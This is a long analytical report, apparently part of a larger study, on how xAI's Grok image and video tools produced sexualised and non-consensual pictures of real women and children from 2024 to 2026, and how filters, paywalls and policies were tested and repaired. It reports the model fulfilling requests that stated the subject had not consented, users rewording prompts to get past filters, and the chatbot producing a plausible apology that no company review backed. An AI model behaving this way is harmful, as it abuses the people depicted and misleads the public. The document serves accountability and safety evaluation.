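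Grok had some protection against sexual pictures. In *Elon Musk touts uncensored AI images on X's chatbot*, Goldman (2024) described asking several times for a nude picture of Taylor Swift and getting a modest, clothed one each time. But Axios reported that The Guardian had obtained pictures from Grok of Swift, Harris and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in lingerie. The safeguards apparently applied only to nudity, much as Google's output guidelines later did.

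The limits changed within days. On the Wednesday after the release, X users were posting nude pictures that they said Grok had made, and on Thursday NPR could not reproduce them. By Friday Grok refused to draw people holding guns, although slightly rewording the request got around the new rule. Either X or Black Forest Labs was probably adding safeguards while the public used the product. Testers could easily have found both the gun and lingerie problems before release, since Shane Jones had publicly reported very similar pictures from Microsoft's tool five months earlier.

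X did not answer NPR's questions. Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world" and reposted pictures that users had made with it. Goldman thought xAI had deliberately left out substantial safeguards and that this was central to the product's appeal. Musk's fans saw Grok as an answer to Google's Gemini, whose historical pictures Musk had attacked earlier that year. Gemini's refusals were a good reason to build a chatbot that refused less, but they didn't justify letting it generate pictures of a congresswoman in lingerie.

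### Aurora and the first promise of photo editing

In December 2024 xAI replaced Flux with its own model, Aurora. It appeared on X one weekend, disappeared, and returned within days, free for all users, according to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk’s X Rolls Out ‘Photorealistic’ AI Image Generator to All Users* (2024). From then on xAI controlled the model and its training data as well as the filters around it.

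Aurora handles text and images as a single sequence and predicts each piece from those before it, so it can alter a photo that a user supplies. xAI's *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024) promised X users photo editing "soon" and praised Aurora's realistic portraits, but did not mention safeguards.

xAI also published side-by-side comparisons with other image models. In one of them, which appears in The Decoder's *xAI's new Aurora model creates ultra-realistic AI images with Grok 2* (2024), Google's and OpenAI's models refused to draw Musk. xAI seems to have regarded a refusal to depict a public figure as a weakness in a competitor. Aurora itself had few such limits. Engadget's *Grok’s new ‘Aurora’ image generator is back* cited a test in which it agreed to draw a bloodied Trump.

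xAI's written rules were stricter than its product. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from 2 January, banned depicting "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", sexualising children, violating anyone's privacy and getting around safeguards. It also stated xAI's aim to "maximize your control" over the service. The policy did not mention undressing people in photos, though SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) does, which the company issued under its later name.

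A second gap in the rules was that xAI's *Terms of Service* (June 2025) did not apply to Grok on X, where users had to accept X's terms instead. A woman whose photo was altered on X therefore depended mainly on how X interpreted its own rules for protection.

### Undressing requests in public replies

In March 2025, X began letting users call on Grok in replies to posts. By early May, people were using it to undress women. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, alerted 404 Media, which covered the practice in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025). Newcombe wrote in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that Grok refused to make the women fully nude but put them in lingerie or bikinis. Grok usually posted the result under the woman's photo. The practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya.

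DUBAWA, a West African fact-checking organisation, spoke to one of the women. On the day she posted a photo of herself, another user used Grok to replace her clothes with a bra. She reported the post, and X emailed her to say it had not broken the rules. Her followers reported that user's account, but X suspended it for only a few minutes. She blocked Grok to feel comfortable posting again. An altered picture of a different woman had 121,700 views by 24 May.

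X's non-consensual nudity policy banned intimate pictures made or shared without the person's consent, and gave the example of putting someone's face on a nude body. DUBAWA thought the edits broke this policy. X's reply to the woman suggests that its moderators read the policy more narrowly, at least in her case. A better image filter would not have solved that problem, because X had seen the picture and decided it could stay.

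When an activist asked Grok to explain its behavior, it generated a reply that described a gap in the safeguards and a forthcoming review of the policies on consent. Several outlets quoted the reply, but a chatbot can generate a plausible apology whether or not anyone at the company is reviewing its policies. X itself had not commented when 404 Media published its story.

xAI did make a change. After the story, Grok answered similar requests with a refusal on pictures posted after 7 May, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. The magazine noted that xAI had reportedly fixed an earlier version that put Harris in a bikini, and asked why the restriction had not covered every recognisable person. If that report was right, xAI had met this exact problem with a politician and solved it only for well-known people. The targets in May were mostly ordinary women with few means of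 getting the company's attention.

### The spicy setting

On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from written descriptions and turns them into short videos. TechRadar's *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode* reported that Musk encouraged people to think of it as "AI Vine", after a defunct app for short videos. Users could set a video to custom, normal, fun or spicy. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* quoted an xAI employee who wrote shortly before the release that the spicy setting "can do nudity" and that the tool would make photorealistic videos of people. The employee later deleted the posts.

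Jess Weatherbed tested the tool for The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) by asking for pictures of Swift enjoying a music festival. She got more than 30, some of them already showing Swift in revealing clothes. She opened one of Swift in a skirt and halter top, chose the spicy setting and confirmed her own birth year. The resulting video showed Swift tearing off her clothes and dancing topless in a thong. This was Weatherbed's first attempt with the tool, and she had not asked for nudity.

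The rest of her test shows that xAI had built in some limits. When she asked directly for nude pictures, of Swift or anyone else, she got blank squares. Grok Imagine would generate realistic pictures of children, and the spicy setting was still available for those pictures, but it only added ordinary movement. With other pictures of Swift, the setting sometimes just made her sway, but in several more videos it removed most of her clothes.

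A filter on the user's words could not have stopped the topless video, because the words were harmless and the sexual content came from the "spicy" setting. To prevent it, xAI needed either an output classifier or a rule that withheld the spicy treatment from recognisable people. The results for children suggest that xAI could already withhold it according to who was in the picture, but it had not done so for the woman in the video, who is one of the most famous in the world.

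One reporter's session cannot show how often this happened. Early users found it slightly tricky to get nudity, according to PetaPixel, and the tool refused to make some pictures of real people, including one of a pregnant Trump. But *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) reported that other outlets also got suggestive or nude videos of celebrities, including the actor Timothée Chalamet. A tester at xAI who tried the new setting on a few celebrities would very probably have seen what Weatherbed saw.

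The company also had unusually close experience of the problem. Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) recalled that when the sexual pictures of Swift spread across X in January 2024, X declared a "zero-tolerance policy" towards such content. Eighteen months later, a tool from Musk's AI company was making videos of Swift that X's rules would have prohibited. In the BBC's *Elon Musk's AI accused of making explicit AI Taylor Swift videos*, Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft legislation on pornographic deepfakes, called this misogyny "by design". The setting was certainly designed to produce nudity, but it is less clear that anyone at xAI wanted it to work on Swift, since the company's policy forbade pornographic likenesses. Little in the product enforced that policy for adults.

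The anti-violence organisation RAINN pointed out in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse* that the Take It Down Act had become law only that May. The Act made it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. Ars Technica reported that X did not comment on Weatherbed's findings and that Musk spent the day promoting Grok Imagine and inviting users to share what they had made.

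### The case for legal adult content

xAI had a principle behind its permissive rules, though it never defended them at the length that Joanne Jang defended OpenAI's. At Grok's launch in 2023 the company advertised that it would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems rejected, and Musk complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. On this view adults should decide what they want to read and see, and the law should set the limits.

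Musk stated the rule for pictures most clearly in January 2026, when he said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal and would follow the laws of each country or state. In the United States, with the adult setting on, it would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", which he compared to an R-rated film. He said that if somebody tricked Grok into doing something unexpected, the company fixed the fault immediately.

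Allowing erotic pictures of invented adults is a reasonable position. The pictures show no real person who could be humiliated, much of the material is lawful, and X had allowed adult content long before Musk bought it. Harm to a particular person is a stronger reason for OpenAI's ban on sexual deepfakes than for its ban on erotic pictures.

But Musk's rule works only if the product can reliably tell an imaginary adult from a real one and an adult from a child. Permitting adult content takes more safety work than banning it, because a company that bans all nudity can block a doubtful picture without working out who is in it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line would face more grey areas. Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for child abuse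 reports, said that such a company must take very strong measures to keep out anything involving children.

The legal standard also leaves out much of the abuse women on X had complained about. Editing a photo to show a stranger in a bikini may be lawful in many places, so Musk's promise to obey the law did not commit Grok to refusing such requests.

The age rules were loose for a product with a spicy setting. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) allowed users as young as 13 with a parent's permission and warned that some features could lead to "sexual situations". Weatherbed was asked for her birth year when she used the spicy setting, but she did not have to prove it.

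### The warning about uploaded photos

Ten days after the release, 15 consumer, privacy and child-safety groups asked US attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), included results from a test on 11 August. The groups found that xAI did not offer the spicy setting for real photos users uploaded, but the setting still produced nude videos from pictures Grok Imagine had generated, and users could make those pictures resemble particular people.

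The groups called the restriction "a small moderation choice" and warned that xAI could reverse it at any moment. They predicted that lifting it would release "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", and noted that Musk had a record of removing safeguards from X in the name of free speech.

The letter also alleged that xAI was knowingly helping people break the laws 38 states had passed against AI-made NCII, and that it deceived people by training on their photos without their consent. The evidence for the training claim was thin, since xAI did not disclose its training data and the groups inferred its contents from a study of another dataset. They had better evidence on the age check, because the mobile app preset the birth year to 2000 and a child only had to accept it.

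It is unclear when xAI restricted uploaded photos, or how far. The groups found no spicy option for them in August. But PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology site that relied largely on complaints from Reddit users, reported that Grok had stopped making explicit videos from uploaded pictures in October, which implies that some users had been making them until then. The August restriction may have covered only the spicy button and not written instructions, or xAI may have loosened it in between. In December, the same site reported that users were finding the filters much stricter for other videos too. xAI does not appear to have announced either change, so users' complaints are the main evidence for both.

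The forecast came true after X made photo editing available to every account in December 2025, though people used it to make sexualised still pictures rather than spicy videos. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, reminded the authorities of the August letter and described the abuse as the result of "foreseeable and purposeful choices". The groups had named the company, the kind of safeguard and the likely result about four months ahead, which made their warning far more specific than the Internet Watch Foundation's general forecasts about AI-made abuse imagery. They had addressed the letter to the authorities, not to xAI, but it was public and concerned one of the company's newest products.

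### What workers told Business Insider

People inside xAI had seen signs of the same demand. In September 2025 Business Insider published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 current and former workers, 12 of whom said they had come across sexually explicit material in their jobs. Their accounts included users' requests for AI-made CSAM, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025). Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* reported that some workers said Grok had produced CSAM in some cases.

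Tangermann reported in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that one former worker had quit over the amount of upsetting material and another was shocked by how many people were looking for it. The interviews show that staff were seeing attempts to make abuse imagery at least three months before the December launch. They do not prove that Grok attracted more of these requests than its rivals, since every large AI company receives them.

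NCMEC told Business Insider that xAI filed no reports for 2024, when NCMEC received 67,000 reports involving generative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed some. In its policy from January 2025, xAI promised to report suspected CSAM. The lack of reports for 2024 is weak evidence that xAI ignored cases it knew about, because Grok could make images for less than five months of that year and X may have filed reports about its own site under its own name. It may equally mean that xAI made little effort to find such cases.

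### The Washington Post investigation

The fullest account of xAI's decisions is a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, published in February 2026, after the scandal. They obtained documents and interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and several people familiar with Musk's thinking, some of whom spoke anonymously. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to detailed requests for comment.

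The best-documented claim is that in spring 2025 xAI sent a waiver to its human data team, which helped to shape Grok's answers. The Post had a copy, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The waiver asked staff to agree to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" and warned that this might traumatise them. Some staff took it as a sign that xAI was now willing to produce whatever would attract users. The waiver alone does not prove that, because a company that wanted to block sexual pictures would also need people to look at them, and would be right to warn them first.

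Other evidence makes the employees' reading more likely. Two people said that Musk, who was constantly at xAI's offices after he left his government post in May, repeatedly promoted in meetings a new measure of how long people spent talking to Grok, called "user active seconds". The Post also obtained and verified code from Grok's website containing the instructions for xAI's AI companions, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani. The instructions told Ani to be jealous, possessive and always somewhat aroused, and told another companion to leave users "wanting more". They are direct evidence that xAI used sexual content to hold people's attention, although they concern conversation and contain nothing about pictures of real people.

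The claims about labelling come from unnamed workers. Labellers describe or rate pictures and answers, and developers use their work to teach a model what to produce. Three people said xAI had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two people said the rule had changed by summer 2025. One of them, who worked on the image generator, said they were told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. xAI could have used such labels to train a filter as well as a generator. A worker on Grok's audio said their team regularly trained it on explicit conversations, which suggests that xAI wanted at least some of its products to generate sexual content.

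The worker on the image generator also said that requests to undress people had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them. If this is even roughly right, the refusals that xAI added in May achieved very little. But the estimate is one person's impression, based on pictures that came up for review and may not have been typical. The Post also did not specify whether a bikini counted as fulfilling the request, or how much of the estimate came from before the May change. A June post on X about Grok's edits of real women gives some independent support to the view that the change failed. It drew more than 27 million views, so by then X's managers could hardly have been unaware of the complaints.

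According to two people, X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual pictures of children or celebrities. The Post did not quote the messages or say that it had seen them, so it is unclear who received the warnings or when. Two people also said that X's safety staff struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Shane Jones had faced a similar obstacle at Microsoft.

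One person said X's existing filters were a poor defence against newly edited photos because they relied mainly on hash matching to find CSAM. Two people told the Post that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with dozens at OpenAI and other rivals. According to Herald Business, The Information later reported that the team had about six members in late 2025 and that engineers were disturbed to see Grok make pornography from real people's photos. Both figures could be right if the team grew towards the end of the year. The Post described the team's job as preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, so its size only roughly indicates how many people worked on sexual pictures.

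A small group of senior managers was responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. In early December, three of them announced that they were leaving. X opened photo editing to every account that same month. Siddiqui and colleagues did not report why the three managers were leaving.

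## Photo editing inside X and its repairs, December 2025 to November 2026

When the three xAI managers announced they were leaving, people on X had been asking Grok in public replies to undress women for about seven months. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Over the next two weeks, Grok posted millions of images, a large share of which showed women in underwear, swimwear or sexual poses.

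### What changed in December

The fullest history of the feature is in the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the result of an investigation under Canada's privacy law. It distinguishes three ways to use Grok. The @Grok account replies publicly to posts on X, so anyone who can read the thread can see the pictures it makes. The other two are a private Grok chat tab in X and xAI's separate Grok app and website, where other people can see the pictures only if the user shares them. xAI repaired these products at different times, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

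From March 2025 the @Grok account could make pictures, and from about April it could edit photos. That summer xAI gave it a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face of the person in the original photo. The December button therefore added little new technology, but it put editing in front of everyone who looked at a photo on X, so users no longer had to know that Grok could do it. The button took them to Grok's website, where they could alter the photo and then download the result or post it on X. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Virginia's attorney general, who also says that image generation and editing became available to all users in December.

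According to the commissioner, most of the trouble still came from public replies. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for a picture. In several cases, teenagers had posted photos of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, and men then replied asking for sexualised versions. Grok made those too and posted them in the same thread.

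Because these replies were public, researchers could count the pictures. Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can do that for ChatGPT or Gemini, which is part of why Grok's numbers are so striking.

The surge began a week after the button appeared. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace it to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The button had been available for most of the earlier period, so it cannot explain the jump by itself. Musk's posts probably helped, since they showed his followers what the tool could do and presented it as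 a joke, but the practice was spreading before he joined in.

### Estimates of scale

The New York Times got its total of 4.4 million images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Its reporters ran 525,000 of the images, from 1 to 7 January, through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to classify pictures as sexual or not. They also checked a selection by eye. They concluded that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised pictures of women, and called this a conservative estimate.

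The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had tested Microsoft's tool in 2024, used a smaller random sample from a slightly longer period. It sorted 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them (65%) counted as sexualised, which gives an estimate of about 3 million for the whole period. The center counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

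The two extra days explain little of the gap between 1.8 million and 3 million, because they added only about 200,000 images of any kind. Part of the gap arises because the center counted men and children as well as women. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal clothing in Bouchaud's sample. If the same was true of the center's sample, about 53% of its images were sexualised pictures of women, still well above the Times's 41%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the Times's caution and the center's decision to count all swimwear. Bouchaud found that 53% of 20,000 images Grok made between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal clothing, which is close to both estimates. A hand check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

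The estimate for children is much less certain. The center found 101 sexualised images in its sample that seemed to show children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age is a bigger problem, because nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an altered picture. Bouchaud reviewed the images that an AI model had marked as showing people of 18 or under and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing, fewer than a third as many as the center found in a sample of the same size. The two counts covered different periods and used different definitions, so neither disproves the other. Some of the children in Bouchaud's sample looked younger than five, which leaves little doubt that they were children.

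None of these figures is a count of NCII, because the researchers did not establish whether each picture showed a real person or whether that person had consented. Some users were altering photos of themselves, some pictures may have shown invented people, and Musk's bikini picture would have met the center's definition. Fox News reported that the monitoring firm Copyleaks, which tried to count only sexualised images of real people with no clear sign of consent, found a conservative rate of about one a minute in Grok's public photo feed. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* put the center's estimate at 190 a minute. Much of the gap comes from Copyleaks's narrower definition, though Copyleaks may also have looked before the peak.

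The true number of NCII images was still very probably large. Most people who used Grok were replying to someone else's post, and public figures appeared in only 6% of the pictures Bouchaud examined, so many of the targets were probably ordinary users. If one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, Grok posted 180,000 such pictures in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos were generally far more explicit than a bikini edit, but people had to visit the site to see them.

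### Repairs to one product at a time

The first public response was an apology that a user prompted Grok to write after it posted a picture of two girls in sexualised clothing on 28 December. Several outlets treated the apology as a statement by xAI, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that the company had said nothing for days. On 2 January the @Grok account posted that it had "identified lapses in safeguards" and was urgently fixing them. Fatimah (2026) also quotes this post in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. It is unclear whether a person at xAI wrote it, but it may have been accurate either way, because the company later told the Canadian commissioner that it had been investigating since 28 December.

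The table lists the changes and what outsiders found when they checked them. The later measurements come from AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), Conger and colleagues, a Verge test described by TechSpot, and a WIRED investigation summarised in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Where it applied | What checks found |
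|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | The @Grok account admits "lapses in safeguards" | No product named | Most of the pictures that Bouchaud collected were still online |
| 8–9 January | Only paying X users can get pictures from @Grok; xAI says it also blocked sexualised edits of identifiable people | Public replies on X | By 13–14 January, under 10% of pictures showed minimal clothing, down from about half; the separate app stayed free |
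| 14 January | X blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothes, for paying users too | Public replies; xAI says also the chat tab, app and website | @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made leotards and one-piece swimsuits; the app and website still made sexual pictures |
| 14 January | X blocks pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where they are illegal | Public replies and the chat tab | In the UK, The Verge could still undress women in photos with free accounts |
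| By June | xAI improves detection of clothing edits and of minors, and ends free use of the Imagine tab | App and website | WIRED found dozens of sexualised pictures and videos of famous women; researchers thought that undressing had become less common |

The paywall drew the most criticism. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate app still made pictures without a subscription. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that the restriction was a blunt instrument and that paying for a month was not much of an obstacle. AI Forensics found that paying users made 22% of @Grok's pictures before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. X was therefore charging for a feature that it knew people were abusing. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people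 without a subscription could still edit images and undress people.

The paywall had some merit as an emergency measure. It immediately cut off most users, and people who have given X their payment details are easier to trace. The number of pictures fell sharply. But payment doesn't show whether a woman is altering her own photo or a man is altering it.

By 13 and 14 January, the share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. X announced its block on revealing edits only on the 14th, so the block cannot have caused much of the fall. The paywall alone probably didn't either, because removing free users would change the share only if they had been much more likely than paying users to request such pictures. The filter xAI says it added on 8 January probably caused much of the fall, though people losing interest in the fad may also have contributed.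 This is the best evidence that xAI could improve the public replies quickly.

The two announcements on 14 January were narrower than they sounded. The first, which The Washington Times (2026) quotes, covered edits through "the Grok account", meaning public replies. The second extended to the chat tab, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Neither mentioned the app or the website. A reader in a country without such a law could reasonably conclude that X still allowed these pictures in the chat tab.

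xAI gave the Canadian commissioner a different account. It said that on 14 January it extended the 8 January filter to the chat tab, the app and the website, for everyone. Yet Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. Both could be true if xAI switched on a filter that did not work well there. Musk seems to have had more confidence in it. On the day of the announcement he asked on X whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation.

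On 19 January AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026). Some of this content may have been within xAI's rules, which allow nude pictures of invented adults. But AI Forensics also reported in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that it was still finding pictures from Grok Imagine of people who appeared to be minors, which xAI forbids everywhere.

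### The Reuters test

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, tested Grok right after X announced the new block. The Independent reported the results in *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The reporters uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for versions in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They told Grok made-up stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed.

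Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests from reporters. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the pictures would be used to degrade the person. One reporter described a shy colleague who had been abused as a child and did not want such pictures. Grok made them, and it made more after the reporter wrote that the man had seen them and was crying.

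Reuters asked xAI for comment and ran a second batch of requests on 27 and 28 January, of which Grok fulfilled 29 of 43. The compliance rate (the share of forbidden requests that a product fulfils) had fallen from 82% to 67%, but Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. With so few requests, a difference of that size would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Grok did not do what the reporters asked in 24 cases, and it called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In the other 17, it gave no answer, showed a general error message or made pictures of somebody else. Some of these failures may have come from safeguards and others from ordinary faults.

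The reporters put identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined every time, usually with a warning about consent. This is strong evidence that xAI could have blocked these requests with existing technology. Image safeguards usually have to infer whether the person in a photo consented, but here the user had written that the person did not, so the chatbot could have refused based on the message alone.

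For the same reason, the test does not prove that the rivals were safe. Someone who wants a bikini picture of a colleague will rarely mention that she would object. People had obtained bikini pictures like this from ChatGPT and Gemini weeks earlier. Reuters also did not request nudity or explicit sex, and Grok may have been stricter about those.

Reuters found that @Grok was no longer producing sexualised pictures in public on the same scale. The failures were apparently in private use, where the pictures attracted less attention. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

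### Public replies after the repairs

Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied the public replies a few weeks later. In late 2025 they had asked X for the data access that EU law offers researchers, and X had declined, so they set up ten accounts that looked at @Grok's latest replies at random times each day from 19 February to 27 March. They collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made a picture in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041.

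An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate picture of a real person and received one. A researcher then checked each one and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the image conversations. In 57 of the confirmed conversations, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

These figures are closer to a count of NCII than the January estimates, because the researchers required a real person, a request for an intimate picture and a result that fulfilled it. They still could not establish consent, since a user who writes about "her" has probably not asked her, but may have. Only one person judged what was intimate, because the researchers wanted to limit how many colleagues had to look at the material. When three of them labelled a sample of 200 conversations, their agreement was substantial but not complete.

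The study left out conversations in which Grok made no picture, so its 3% does not measure how often Grok complied with such requests or refused them. The researchers also have no data from before the January repairs, so they cannot tell how much those repairs achieved. Comparing the 3% with the center's 65% would greatly exaggerate the improvement, because the center counted every picture of someone in swimwear. AI Forensics provides a better guide because it measured the same thing before and after the first repairs, and it found a fall from about half to under 10%.

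But the study shows that the problem continued after the repairs. The daily share was usually in the low single digits and once rose slightly above 6%. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks, at about 41 a day in the sample alone, and the number across all of X must have been higher.

Bikinis had been the best-known request at the start of January, but only 5.2% of the confirmed conversations in the Delft study asked specifically for swimwear. More than half asked for some other sexualised outfit, and 42.2% asked Grok to remove clothing or show more skin. Together with the leotards that Conger and colleagues found, these requests suggest that xAI's January block worked fairly well against bikinis and that people switched to other clothes.

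The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounts made a fifth of the requests, about 34 each in the sample alone. If the paywall was working, all nine were paying customers. X told the Canadian commissioner that it suspended people who repeatedly broke its rules. Nine accounts with dozens of public violations should have been easy to find, but the study doesn't record what happened to them.

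About 86% of the conversations targeted a single person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The researchers' AI model classified 22.7% of the targets as private individuals, but this share is a rough guess because the model assigned people's public roles correctly only about half the time. Musk was among the public figures users targeted most often.

### Checks from March to June 2026

In March, X told the commissioner that its actions had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. It did not give the original number, and xAI gave no figures for the app and website. X also reported that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII after complaints from users in Canada. That number depends on how many people complained and what X accepted as a violation, so it is a poor measure of how many such posts existed.

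In April NBC reported on sexualised deepfakes made with Grok. X's safety team responded that the company prohibits users from making explicit deepfakes without consent and from using its tools to undress real people.

WIRED looked again in June, going through hundreds of public links to Grok's website, and found dozens of highly sexualised pictures and videos of celebrities and of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the congresswoman whom Grok had drawn in lingerie in 2024. Some were cartoonish and others photorealistic. Links to some had appeared on X only days before. Grok's website doesn't show when a user made a picture, so some of the material may have predated the latest filters. The pictures and links disappeared after WIRED asked about them, although neither xAI nor X replied.

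WIRED also tried some of the requests behind these pictures on other products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked them. Gemini rejected one but answered another with a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

Researchers told WIRED that the filters xAI had added since January seemed to have reduced nudification, and fewer such pictures were appearing on X. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining that Grok had become too strict. Their complaints are decent evidence of a reduction, because these people were trying hard to make the pictures and had no reason to flatter xAI. Ajder still thought that Grok fell short of the other mainstream products.

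### xAI's defence

When Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026, the company, under its new name, published a long statement on X. It said that people who tried to make sexual pictures of children or of real people with Grok Imagine had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) contrasts the statement's serious tone with Musk's first reaction in January, which was to laugh at the altered pictures. xAI had given the Canadian commissioner a similar explanation in the spring, saying that "adversarial users" had used innocent-sounding words to get forbidden pictures and that users bore primary responsibility for what they made.

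Some users did try to get around Grok's limits. WIRED found people avoiding explicit terms and describing what they wanted indirectly, and Virginia's own complaint alleges that users openly shared workarounds. Every company with an image product faces such users, and xAI is right that it has to keep adjusting its filters as users change tactics.

But evasion is a poor explanation for what happened in January. The most prominent words in the requests Bouchaud collected were plain ones about bikinis and clothing. The Reuters reporters were open about their purpose, and Grok still fulfilled most of their requests. There may also have been little to evade. xAI's policy banned pornographic likenesses, but X didn't announce a block on putting real people in bikinis until 14 January, so someone who asked for a bikini picture before then was exploiting a gap in the rules as much as a weakness in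 the filter.

The company also wrote in November that Grok's protections are meant to reject all requests for "explicit images of minors or real people". Most of the pictures that caused the scandal seem to have been suggestive without showing nudity, so they may not count as "explicit", and the company's statement could be accurate without covering most of the women who complained.

xAI's claim that it acted promptly is easier to check, because the company supplied the dates. It says it began investigating on 28 December. Eleven days later, on 8 January, it put the paywall and the first filter on public replies, and it says it extended the filter to its other products on 14 January. Nearly all of the 4.4 million images the Times counted appeared in between.

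Eleven days is not slow for building a filter that can tell an abusive edit from an ordinary one, but xAI could have stopped @Grok from editing photos of people in the meantime and kept everything else running. Google did much the same in 2024 when it stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The paywall shows that xAI could switch off image-making for most users whenever it chose. The commissioner called the response "insufficient and untimely".

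xAI and X said that they also searched for forbidden pictures from 28 December onwards and removed them. They did remove some, but slowly. Of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

The company has pursued individual users more energetically. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*), and by November it had filed at least three such suits. It also says it notifies the police, and it now sends reports to NCMEC, which received none from it for 2024. But Harrison Dupré reports that, according to NCMEC, xAI almost always leaves out key information, which makes more than 90% of its reports useless.

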